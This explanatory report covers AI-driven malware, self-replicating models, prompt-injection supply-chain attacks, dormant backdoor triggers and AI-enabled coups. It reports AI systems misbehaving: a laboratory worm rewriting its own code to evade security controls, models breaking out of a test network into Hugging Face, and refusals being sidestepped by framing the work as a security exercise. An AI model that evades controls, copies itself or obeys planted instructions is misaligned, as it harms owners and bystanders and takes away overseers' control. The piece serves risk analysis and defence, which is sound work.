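The projection is much weaker evidence than the trials. It assumes five contacts per round, but nobody measured how often OpenClaw agents with different owners talk to one another. The model also lets any agent meet any other, whereas many personal agents probably share a chat with only a few. The researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly in practice, because real chats are full of other messages and people might notice an agent asking another to change its settings. The model predicts that the worm dies out if agents have one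 contact per round instead of five and owners clean half of the infected agents each round.

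## What changes when malicious code can rewrite itself?

AgentWorm's text changed by accident as it passed from agent to agent. Virus writers have made their code change on purpose since about 1990, to get past scanners that look for known malicious code.

Such a scanner relies on signatures, which are sequences of bytes that appear in a known malicious program and, ideally, in no legitimate one. An analyst picks a distinctive sequence from a copy of the program and adds it to a list, and every computer with the scanner checks its files against that list. This method is fast and rarely raises false alarms, but it works only if the next copy contains the same bytes.

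### Wrapping, code and plan

A virus can encrypt most of its code with a new key for each copy, so that the encrypted bytes never match. It still needs a short piece of readable code to decrypt the rest, and scanners in the late 1980s looked for that piece. Polymorphic viruses evaded these scanners by changing the decryption code too, for instance by reordering its instructions or adding some that do nothing. The American programmer Mark Washburn wrote one of the first, 1260, in 1990. Soon afterwards, a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, an add-on that made other people's viruses polymorphic.

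Scanner makers responded by running a suspicious program in a simulated computer until it decrypted itself, then looking for a signature in the decrypted code. This worked because that code was the same in every copy.

Later viruses, called metamorphic, rewrote all of their code. For example, adding 4 to a number has the same effect as adding 5 and subtracting 1, and a program has thousands of places for such a swap. Running the virus in a simulated computer then reveals no constant code to match. But each copy has to carry the rewriting software, which is hard to write and made up about 90% of Simile, a metamorphic virus from 2002.

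An attack that changes its plan goes further than either type of virus, because it can exploit one flaw on one machine and a different flaw on the next.

| What changes | What stays the same | What defenders can look for |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapping | The code inside | Known code, once the program has decrypted itself |
| All of the code | What the code does | Suspicious actions on the machine |
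| The plan of attack | The need to find machines, break in and copy itself | Unusual scans, logins and file transfers between machines |

### Why no scanner can catch every virus

Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved in 1984 that no program can correctly identify every virus. Suppose that someone has a perfect detector, *D*, which examines any program and always answers either "virus" or "harmless". A virus writer can then build a program *V* that contains a copy of *D*, runs it on *V* itself and does the opposite of what the answer predicts:

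$$V \text{ spreads} \iff D(V)=\text{harmless}.$$

If *D* classifies *V* as harmless, *V* spreads, so it is a virus and *D* is wrong. If *D* classifies *V* as a virus, *V* does nothing, so it is harmless and *D* is wrong. *D* therefore cannot classify every program correctly, whatever method it uses.

Detection can still be useful. Cohen's proof shows that every detector is wrong about at least one program, but not that it is wrong often, and a different detector could recognise *V*. The proof also requires *D* to classify every program before it runs. A defender can instead let the program run and monitor what it does. *V* has to copy itself into other programs to spread, and a monitor can block the copying.

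Detecting malicious code by its behaviour also produces errors. It can flag backup software, which reads every file on a disk just as ransomware does, and it can miss a logic bomb, which behaves normally until its condition is met. The method should work better on a robot than on an office computer, because a robot does only a few things. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts trying passwords on other devices in the house is almost certainly under someone else's control.

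### Malware that asks a language model for new code

A language model can now do the rewriting that used to take a skilled programmer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to use a model this way, which Google's security researchers identified in June 2025. It is a Windows script that contacts Google's Gemini model over the internet and requests code that antivirus software will not recognise. One version requested a rewrite of the whole script every hour. Each rewrite had to keep the digital key that gave the script access to Gemini and the request for the next rewrite, or the cycle would have stopped.

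PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its author had disabled the function that would replace its old code with the new. The malware tried to spread by copying itself to USB sticks and shared folders, but Google judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind it.

Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's team found PROMPTFLUX by searching VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files for malware, for code that contacted Gemini. Its developer had been uploading new versions there, probably to test whether scanners caught them. PROMPTFLUX used Gemini to rewrite itself and avoid detection, but contacting Gemini is what allowed Google to find it. Every copy had to contact Gemini, however different it looked, so Google could cut them all off.

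Since then, attackers seem to have used language models more for other purposes than for rewriting malware as it runs. In 2025, the Russian state-backed group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL used a language model to generate commands for collecting a victim's documents, but it did not rewrite its own code. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

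Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) listed several more examples. HONESTCUE uses a model to generate part of its payload. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, contain AI-written filler code meant to make them look harmless. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether daylight saving time is in force. PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. This is closer to changing the plan than the code, because the same program can navigate screens its author never saw.

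The security company Recorded Future (2026) found that attackers in the first half of the year mostly used AI to extend existing malware and methods, not to run fully autonomous attacks. More recent evidence suggests this is changing. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's research in which a criminal used a simple prompt and a set of AI agents to collect thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents automated the attack, but the article does not describe malware that rewrites or copies itself.

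### A worm that works out a new attack for each machine

Earlier worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching the targeted flaws stopped the worms. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype that instead uses a language model to plan its attacks. The researchers ran it only on an isolated virtual network.

Each copy of the worm scans the network, chooses a machine and works out what software it runs. The language model then suggests a likely flaw, plans an attack and writes the commands. If the attack fails, the model revises the plan or tries another flaw. Once the worm has administrator control, it installs a copy of itself, which starts looking for its own targets.

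The model was free, dated from 2025 and was small enough to run on a single graphics card (GPU). The researchers did not retrain it. Small models tend to lose track of long tasks, repeat failed attempts and write faulty code. The harness around the model compensated by splitting the attack into stages, storing what the worm had learned and looking up known flaws. One request to the model produced a plan, and another checked the plan against earlier failures. Copies of the worm also shared any passwords they found and avoided attacking the same machine at the same time.

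The test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and simulated internet-connected devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one common flaw, such as outdated software or a factory-set password. In each of 15 runs, they started the worm on one machine, gave it no information about the others, and let it run for seven days without human help.

| Step | Average result per run | Success rate per attempt |
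|---|---|---|
| Identify the flaw | 31.3 flaws | 82% |
| Gain administrator control | 23.1 machines | 44% |
| Start a new copy | 20.4 machines | 88% |

The paper says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm identified. Dividing 23.1 by the network's 33 machines gives 70%. The worm infected 62% of the machines.

Most attempts to gain control failed, usually because the model chose a sensible attack but made a mistake in the code. The worm still took most of the network because its copies kept trying. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some machines are harder to compromise than others, but a worm can still spread with unreliable attacks if it keeps retrying.

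The researchers also tested the worm on three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Its reference library contained public information about the flaws, including instructions for exploiting two of them, so the worm did not discover them itself. An attacker could add a newly published flaw to the library within hours, whereas many organisations take weeks to install a patch.

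### Why one patch no longer stops it

Suppose there are ten common flaws, and each machine has a 5% chance of having each one, independently of the others. A conventional worm that exploits one of these flaws can infect 5% of machines, and patching that flaw stops it completely. A worm that can exploit all ten can infect 40% of machines, and the same patch lowers this only to 37%, so the worm's reproduction number would hardly change.

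Shutting down an online service would not stop the worm either. PROMPTFLUX depended on Gemini, but the adaptive worm can run its own model on stolen computing power. When it infects a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there, and copies on weaker machines send their prompts to it. A camera or robot could therefore become part of the attack without a powerful chip of its own.

The 15 runs did not fully test this. The researchers had too few GPUs, so every copy used a shared pool that stayed available throughout. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm installed and started the model in 22 of 32 attempts. It can therefore support itself on stolen machines, but it might spread more slowly if it depended on them from the start.

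The worm also sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls, without being instructed to. The researchers could no longer trust its logs, so they checked each machine independently. They also placed the controls that isolated the network outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter them.

The network was much easier to attack than a well-run company's. Every machine had a flaw, each could reach all the others, and there was no antivirus software and nobody trying to stop the attack. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how far the worm would get against active defenders. But the worm also did not hide its traffic, disguise its code or delete evidence, and a criminal developer could add these features to make it harder to find.

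The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of the 33 machines because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. It made unusual network connections, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. Defenders can look for these actions even when every attack is different. Faster chips and better models will leave them less time to detect an attack.

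### Models that copy themselves

A month before the adaptive worm, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could break into a server and set up a working copy of a language model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). On servers the researchers had built for the test, the agent had to find a flaw in a website, extract login details, transfer the model's weights and start the model.

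The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. The table shows how often the copy worked.

| Model doing the copying | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
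| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but it raises some of the figures considerably. With refusals counted, Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in only 7% of its runs. Still, refusals offer weak protection, because a user can often avoid them by describing the job as a security exercise, and anyone with a model's weights can train them away. Claude improved from 6% to 81% in less than a year, and newer models are even more capable.

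In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India after a single prompt. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but it doesn't show that one is reliable. In separate tests of later links in a chain, the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded only 9% and 6% of the time, excluding refusals.

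The agents also had an easier job than a real attacker. Their instructions gave the target's address, and the target had one simple flaw, no defences and a GPU powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle. The copying is hard to hide completely, since the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. But each copy used different settings and transfer methods, so a defender could not rely on a fixed signature.

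### Could household devices run the attacker's model?

In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models may soon be able to find cheap, poorly secured household devices, set them up to run a model and spread among them without a data centre. Its researchers based this on controlled experiments with Android TV boxes and models ranging from small ones such as Qwen3.5-9B to Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026). Spreading this way would remove the main limit on both laboratory demonstrations, which needed expensive GPUs to run the model.

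The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) reports that such replication may be only months away, but Daily Baltic's *Anthropic warns AI agents could spread through connected appliances* (2026) gives this timescale as the worst case. Red Code notes that the research did not demonstrate a fully autonomous worm in the wild. The smallest model that copied itself in the Palisade study had 27 billion weights, three times as many as Qwen3.5-9B. A TV box would run a model far more slowly than a data-centre GPU, and the adaptive worm was slow even on data-centre GPUs. Anthropic's warning is a forecast about better small models, and the rapid improvement in the Palisade results makes it plausible.

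Other experts put less weight on self-replication. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers it probably less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and attacks through suppliers, but a warning of where those threats are heading. The article also cites a 2025 study which argued that copying itself does not make an AI system dangerous, and that its goals, how independently it can act and which tools and networks it can reach matter more.

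This ranking fits the first half of 2026, when attackers still relied mainly on familiar malware. But the adaptive worm exploited the same weaknesses that ordinary criminals do, including old software and reused passwords. An organisation that fixes these to protect itself from ransomware also leaves an adaptive worm with fewer ways in.

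## Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

Attackers have hijacked real machines and AI tools, but there is no public record of anyone triggering a hidden instruction across a fleet of AI agents to cause destruction. Claims about such attacks often mix experiments with real events, but Matsuoka's evidence levels separate them.

| Level | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers built the attack and measured it under controlled conditions | The email worm Morris II |
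| B | A released product or model has the weakness, with no proof of malicious use | The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| C | A product in use contained confirmed malicious code, or someone compromised a real system | The 157 malicious skills in public registries |
| D | Someone asserts a capability or motive without an observation to support it | A rumour that a company has hidden a backdoor in its model |

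Confirmed incidents of every step would not show that the whole attack works, partly because each step is another chance to fail. If an attack has five steps and each independently works 80% of the time, the whole attack works only 33% of the time. Even that figure would be a guess, because researchers test each step in a different setting. A backdoor that works in the laboratory might fail once a customer compresses the model or connects it to another harness, and Matsuoka found no public measurement of how reliably backdoors survive such changes.

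Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the full "Order 66" scenario and no forensic confirmation of a trained backdoor in any released model. Two large cases have become public since then: an attack agent that the security company Symantec caught, and a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Neither involved a dormant instruction activating across a fleet.

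### Sewage pumps and robot vacuums

One of the earliest well-documented hijackings involved an industrial control system with no AI. The 142 sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia, took commands by radio. In early 2000, Vitek Boden, a former site supervisor for the contractor that installed the controls, sent them false commands from his car. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer.

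Abrams and Weiss count at least 46 such trips in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Marine life died, and residents had to live with the stench.

Engineers first blamed installation errors, but the settings kept changing after they reinstalled the software. An investigator noticed that the false messages carried the identity of pumping station 14, which was working properly. He gave the real station a new number, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. The intruder switched to another station's number. The network accepted whatever identity a sender gave, and researchers later found the same weakness in the Jeep's internal network.

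Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April 2000 and found a radio, a laptop and a control computer set to the identity the intruder had used that evening. A court convicted him on 30 counts and sentenced him to two years in prison. According to Queensland Judgments, a legal database, an appeal court set aside six convictions in 2002 but left the sentence in place.

Accounts of his motive differ. Abrams and Weiss describe revenge on his former employer and on the council, which had refused him a job that January. According to OODA Loop (2004), he hoped the council would hire him as a consultant to clean up the pollution. Both could be true, and on either account he aimed the spills at the council and was not trying to injure residents.

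The person who took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in May 2024 seems to have wanted to upset people. Besides the robots in Minnesota and Los Angeles, a third in El Paso shouted racial slurs at its owners until they unplugged it, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. It is unclear how many robots were hijacked in total. Daniel Swenson, who owned the Minnesota robot, thought the voice belonged to "a kid, maybe a teenager", according to Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024). That is only his impression, but no ransom demand or theft has come to light that would suggest another aim. Swenson worried more about the camera, because his children showered near where the family kept the robot.

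### Attacks through coding assistants

In July 2025, a hacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, an AI assistant that programmers add to their code editor. The instruction was to delete the user's files and disrupt their cloud services. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), the hacker submitted a change to the product's public source code on 13 July and claims to have then received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". Amazon's cloud division attributes the breach to an access token with overly broad permissions.

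The altered version was public for two days, Fortune (2025) reports. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but this is not the number who received the altered version. AWS said in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running and that the code had changed nothing on customers' systems.

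The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", and reportedly made the code defective on purpose as a warning. Matsuoka treats the defect as an accident. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is right, but either way Amazon shipped the instruction to its customers, and only the defect kept it from running.

The next month, thieves stole a publishing token for Nx, a tool for building software with more than 4 million downloads a week, and released malicious versions of it. The malware looked for AI coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on each victim's computer and tried to make them search for sensitive files without asking the user's permission. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Target Popular Nx Build System in First AI-Weaponized Supply Chain Attack* reports that the thieves took thousands of credentials. The malware also searched by itself,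 so this figure does not show how much the assistants contributed.

Nobody had tampered with the models behind these assistants. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority gets it to act for them. Checking the model for a backdoor would not have prevented the attack, because the malware was already on the computer and could start the assistant just as the owner could.

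Two later attacks came closer to parts of the Order 66 scenario. In November 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total. It stole credentials and was designed to destroy the files in the user's home folder if it could neither send the credentials out nor spread further. Matsuoka calls this the strongest real evidence of rapid spread combined with a destructive payload, although how often the worm destroyed anything is unknown.

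In May 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages and added itself to a coding agent's startup settings, so it ran again at the start of each session. AgentWorm had used a similar method to persist in the laboratory. But both Shai-Hulud worms spread as ordinary code and did not use a language model to persuade or plan.

### Hijacked models and a $6.3 billion theft

In the summer of 2026, Symantec's researchers set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service on the internet. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the decoy attracted an attack agent designed to carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval, using about 74 tools. The agent looked for exposed AI models and used them to plan its attacks, so the models' owners paid for the computing and the attackers were harder to trace. Its instructions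 covered breaking into other systems, stealing credentials and databases, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency.

The owner of a hijacked model might notice only a larger bill, while attackers use the model against someone else. The decoy did not run the attackers' tools, so the capture shows what the attackers intended but not how many victims they reached. Symantec, which sells security products, says none of the techniques was new but that combining them in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

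The Binance theft did far more financial damage. Binance's account begins in June 2026, when an engineer on its wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. The company found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they posed as recruiters for a fake company and approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, they asked the engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.

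On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five online wallets holding 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. They then took bitcoin and other currencies. The withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026).

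By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and Binance promised to cover all customer losses. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies the accusation.

In this real case, attackers turned a company's AI tool against it, but they also needed working credentials, a service that accepted their script, and two engineers to download something.

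### What the attackers wanted

| Case | Apparent aim | Basis for that judgement | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Revenge, or paid work | Boden's dealings with the council | Pollution, dead wildlife, repair costs |
| Ecovacs, 2024 | Harassment | The abuse and an owner's impression | Distress and loss of privacy |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Exposing weak security | The hacker's own statement | No customer systems changed |
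| Nx, 2025 | Credentials | What the malware collected | Thousands of credentials stolen |
| Symantec's agent, 2026 | Computing power, credentials and cryptocurrency | The captured instructions | Unknown |
| Binance, 2026 | Money | The theft itself | $6.3 billion stolen, partly recovered |

In the three most recent cases, the attackers wanted money or something they could sell or use. Only the Ecovacs attackers appear to have aimed to harm people, by causing distress rather than physical injury. Boden accepted a risk to public health, but his grievance was against the council and his former employer. Stuxnet, which was far more sophisticated, targeted centrifuges rather than the people who worked near them.

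Six prominent cases are not a representative sample, so we can't infer from them that one in six hijackers wants to hurt people. An attacker's aims can also change once they have control. The person who shouted through Swenson's vacuum could have driven it under someone's feet on a staircase, and the thieves behind Shai-Hulud 2.0 included a destructive payload in case the theft failed.

### Why has nobody turned a whole fleet against its owners?

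One possible explanation is that turning a hijacked machine against people doesn't make money. A criminal who controls a machine usually earns most by keeping it working and avoiding notice, as Mirai's operators did with hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers. A hijacker earns nothing by making a delivery robot ram pedestrians, and its owner will soon switch it off. Criminals can also steal large sums without controlling a fleet of machines, as the Binance thieves did when they took billions.

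This is a good explanation of why ordinary criminals have preferred theft, but it doesn't show that mass hijacking will stay rare. Extortion could make it profitable, because an attacker who can stop every robot in a warehouse can demand payment to restart them. IOActive's ransomware for SoftBank robots demonstrated the technique in a laboratory, and the WannaCry attackers used the same business model on ordinary computers.

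Some attackers also don't need a profit. The Ecovacs intruder and the Amazon Q hacker had other motives, and the Amazon Q hacker got an instruction into an official release with apparently little effort. A government preparing for war might value a hijacked fleet for the damage it could do. It would also have good reason to keep its access secret until the war began, so a period without known attacks is weak evidence of what governments could do.

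The other explanation is that few machines have been worth hijacking for their power to act. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can frighten a family but do little else, and AI agents with access to files, money and passwords are recent. The four cases above that involve AI tools all date from July 2025 or later. Companies are still giving agents more authority. According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), Binance began to let AI agents trade on customers' accounts in August 2026, two months before the theft. There was no built-in limit on losses, so customers had to limit the risk themselves by using separate subaccounts.

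Agents can already do serious damage outside a laboratory, even without a hijacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, and no human had directed the models' individual steps. In a separate test, an Anthropic model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Matsuoka counts both as confirmed incidents but not as backdoor attacks. No outsider had taken control of the models, so these weren't hijackings either, but a hijacker could use the same abilities.

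A shortage of capable machines can't be the whole explanation, because large vulnerable fleets have existed for years. The Jeep flaw of 2015 affected hundreds of thousands of vehicles, any of which could have killed someone, but no criminal is known to have used it, so opportunity was not enough without a motive. If motive is the main limit, theft through agents should grow as companies deploy more of them, while destruction stays rare. If the number of capable machines is the main limit, both should grow. So far theft has clearly grown. Destructive code has also appeared in Amazon Q and Shai-Hulud 2.0, but the code in Amazon Q failed to run and the code in Shai-Hulud 2.0 was a fallback.

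Capable agents have also not been in wide use long enough for the lack of a mass attack to be reassuring. If such attacks happened at random, once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in the first two years would still be $e^{-2/5}$, or about 67%.

Some attacks may also be missing from the public record because they looked like faults. In Maroochy, engineers took weeks to establish that someone was interfering with the pumps, even though sewage was spilling into the rivers. A hijacked agent that copies files leaves much less to notice. After reviewing its hacking tests, Anthropic contacted the organisations whose systems its models had broken into, and two of them had not detected the intrusion.

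## Why is a hijacking a different danger from stolen data?

Most attackers who have taken over AI tools so far wanted to steal something, but hijacking a system that can act also lets an intruder control what it does. The flaw in Shark's cloud service would have let an attacker copy the map of a stranger's home, which is a breach of confidentiality, or run commands on the vacuum inside it, which is a breach of integrity.

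### From copying information to using authority

Stolen data usually does little damage until somebody uses it. A thief with a copied card number still has to buy something, and the bank may decline the payment or refund the customer. This extra step normally leaves a chance to prevent the harm after the theft.

A data thief usually has to use what was stolen to do further harm, but a hijacker can often skip that step because the hijacked system already has permission to act. Suppose a company gives its AI agent a password to its cloud account so that the agent can delete old files. The cloud service checks the password but not the reason for the deletion, so it will also delete files for an attacker who controls the agent. Giving the agent more authority can make it more useful to the company, but a hijacker would gain that authority too.

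A hijacked AI system still works without a person approving each step, so the owner has lost control of it and the attacker doesn't need to supervise it. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a system is arguably no longer autonomous, since an outsider now influences what it does. That is a fair point about the word "autonomous", but the system can still act without supervision.

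Theft and sabotage also require different conditions. Matsuoka lists five that must hold for an agent with a hidden malicious rule to leak a secret: the agent has access to the secret, something triggers the rule, the agent has the authority to act, there is a route out of the network, and someone can receive the result. Blocking the route out therefore stops the leak, but it does not stop an agent from deleting the company's files, because deletion needs no route out and no recipient.

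A hijacked machine that moves can cause physical harm within seconds, and no backup can repair an injury such as a crushed hand. Irreversibility is a less clear difference between hijacking and data theft, because a leaked medical record can't be recalled either, and a company with good backups can undo a hijacked agent's deletions in an afternoon.

A hijacking can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the product. A pedestrian hit by a hijacked delivery robot didn't choose its maker, can't install its updates and won't receive a recall notice. Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, the security term for a disloyal employee, because the robot is already inside. They also point out that a criminal who acts through a robot is less likely to be hurt or identified than one who turns up in person.

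### Five reasons the damage can be so large

To illustrate the Order 66 scenario, Matsuoka imagines a company that runs the same AI agent on its developers' laptops and on the servers that build its software, and also uses it to manage its cloud accounts. A popular add-on contains the dormant rule, which is to delete every file and backup the agents can reach. Months later, the agents read a routine email about a technical fault, which triggers the rule.

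Companies usually plan for one laptop or server to fail while the others keep working. That plan doesn't work here because every agent has the same add-on and reads the same email. Matsuoka calls this correlated exposure, the first of his five reasons why such an attack could be unusually damaging.

A hijacking also travels through channels the company trusts, such as software updates, shared memory and internal messages. Staff have little reason to suspect these channels, and shutting them down stops much of the company's ordinary work too.

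The agents also have different levels of authority, so the same rule does more damage in some than in others. A tester who tried the add-on only on an agent that drafts text would badly underestimate the danger. Even that agent adds to the danger, because it may pass the message on to one that can do more.

The person who triggers the hidden rule need not be the one who planted it. Someone else could discover or buy the trigger years later, even if the original attacker has lost interest or gone to prison, and use it for a purpose that attacker never had. Matsuoka concludes that companies can't rely on a trigger staying secret.

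Finally, the attack can damage the company's ability to recover. Suppose the company keeps two backups, each with a 1% chance of being unusable. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is only 1 in 10,000. But if the agent can delete both with its password, so can a hijacker, and the second backup adds almost no protection. Restoring a backup from the dormant months could also bring the rule back, since the backup may contain it.

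Recovery could be hard with robots because, as Vermeer and colleagues note, the trained people who could restore basic services after a large attack might be scarce if robots had taken over many of their jobs.

Matsuoka bases these reasons on how agents work, not on measured losses, and some of them also apply to theft. For example, the thieves who altered the Nx software tool used a trusted update channel to reach many victims at once. Damage to a victim's ability to recover is more specific to sabotage, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

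### Ten thousand faults and one attacker

Some invented numbers show how much correlated failure matters. Suppose a company has 10,000 delivery robots on the streets, and each develops a harmful fault once per million hours of operation, independently of the others. In half an hour, the expected number of harmful faults across the fleet is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.005.$$

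There is about a one in 200 chance of any harmful fault in that half hour, and about a one in 80,000 chance of two or more, so the company can reasonably plan for one accident at a time.

Now suppose that one attacker controls all the robots and makes each of them do something harmful once a minute. If the company takes half an hour to stop them, they can take

$$10{,}000 \times 30 = 300{,}000$$

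harmful actions. This is 60 million times the expected number of faults.

That ratio exaggerates the difference in risk because it compares an ordinary half hour with one in which an attack is certain. Many of the robots' actions would also hurt nobody, for instance because the street was empty. Suppose that one in 1,000 causes an injury, for a total of 300 injuries per attack, and that every harmful fault injures one person. If the robots run all year, faults would injure about 88 people. Attacks would injure more people than faults if they succeeded more often than about once every three and a half years. Whether hijacking is the larger risk therefore depends on how often attacks succeed, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

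Even without an attacker, a shared cause can make many robots fail at once. A software bug could strike all 10,000 robots together, but so rarely that the expected number of faults in half an hour is still 0.005. The chance of 10,000 faults in that half hour would then be one in two million. If the faults were independent, it would be one in a number with about 63,000 digits. When the shared bug does strike, there may not be enough ambulances or repair crews to deal with all the failures.

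Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a motor will fail, and that rate doesn't usually jump because someone has read about a flaw. But attackers choose when to strike, so the rate of attacks can jump overnight when a researcher publishes a flaw or a war begins. A fleet's good safety record is therefore weak evidence about its risk from hijacking.

### Soldiers can refuse an order

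On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. He needed a lot of people to do this. An earlier I-CONnect account reports that about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances and more than 200 soldiers moved in. Lawmakers forced their way past soldiers and voted the decree down (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and martial law ended after six hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, attributed this partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders only passively.

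*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, a study of dictators and their armies, distinguishes two kinds of disloyalty that can bring down a ruler. An army can stage a coup, or it can fail to protect the ruler from an uprising. Both depend on people who can decide to disobey orders.

A robot that accepts any correctly signed command offers no such protection. If robots had surrounded the parliament in Seoul, the lawmakers could not have counted on any of them to hesitate, and the outcome might have depended on who held the cryptographic keys used to sign their commands. A hijacker who stole those keys would have had the same power over the robots as the president.

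People worried about this well before current AI. Human Rights Watch's *Ban Killer Robots* (2012) warned that autocrats could turn fully autonomous weapons on their own people. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) argued that a ruler with such weapons would no longer need to buy supporters' loyalty. It also considered the objection that rulers would still need large bureaucracies to survive.

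In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) imagine AI systems that surpass human experts and could replace soldiers, civil servants and other workers. They describe three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone could build in a secret loyalty, a backdoor that makes the system serve one person while appearing to obey the law. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI good enough at strategy and hacking to help them seize power, perhaps by breaking into the robots that an army already uses. Davidson and colleagues argue that controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

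Secret loyalties and break-ins are hijackings because they give control to someone who has no right to it. A president who gives an illegal order to machines that officially answer to the president is misusing them, which is a different problem. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup. In the online discussion of their report, one reader was just as afraid of hackers, who could impersonate a trusted official or secretly alter the code that trains the model. Limiting control to a small, trusted group does not help if an outsider can pose as a member.

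An outside hijacker would face a harder task than an insider. The insider can spend months giving orders that look lawful, while the hijacker has to keep control as the army tries to cut the machines off. Taking over a country also requires much more than surrounding a building. But a foreign government might not want to rule, and could be satisfied if, for an hour, the other side's weapons stopped working or fired on their own troops.

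The military shift toward autonomous weapons makes the question more urgent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a US programme, Replicator, to deploy thousands of cheap autonomous drones, and growing interest in interconnected swarms. One reason for autonomy is that an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely controlled weapon. If a drone needs no link, an intruder has fewer chances to send it false commands in flight, but its operators also have fewer chances to call it back. If someone tampered with its software before launch, there may be no way to stop it.

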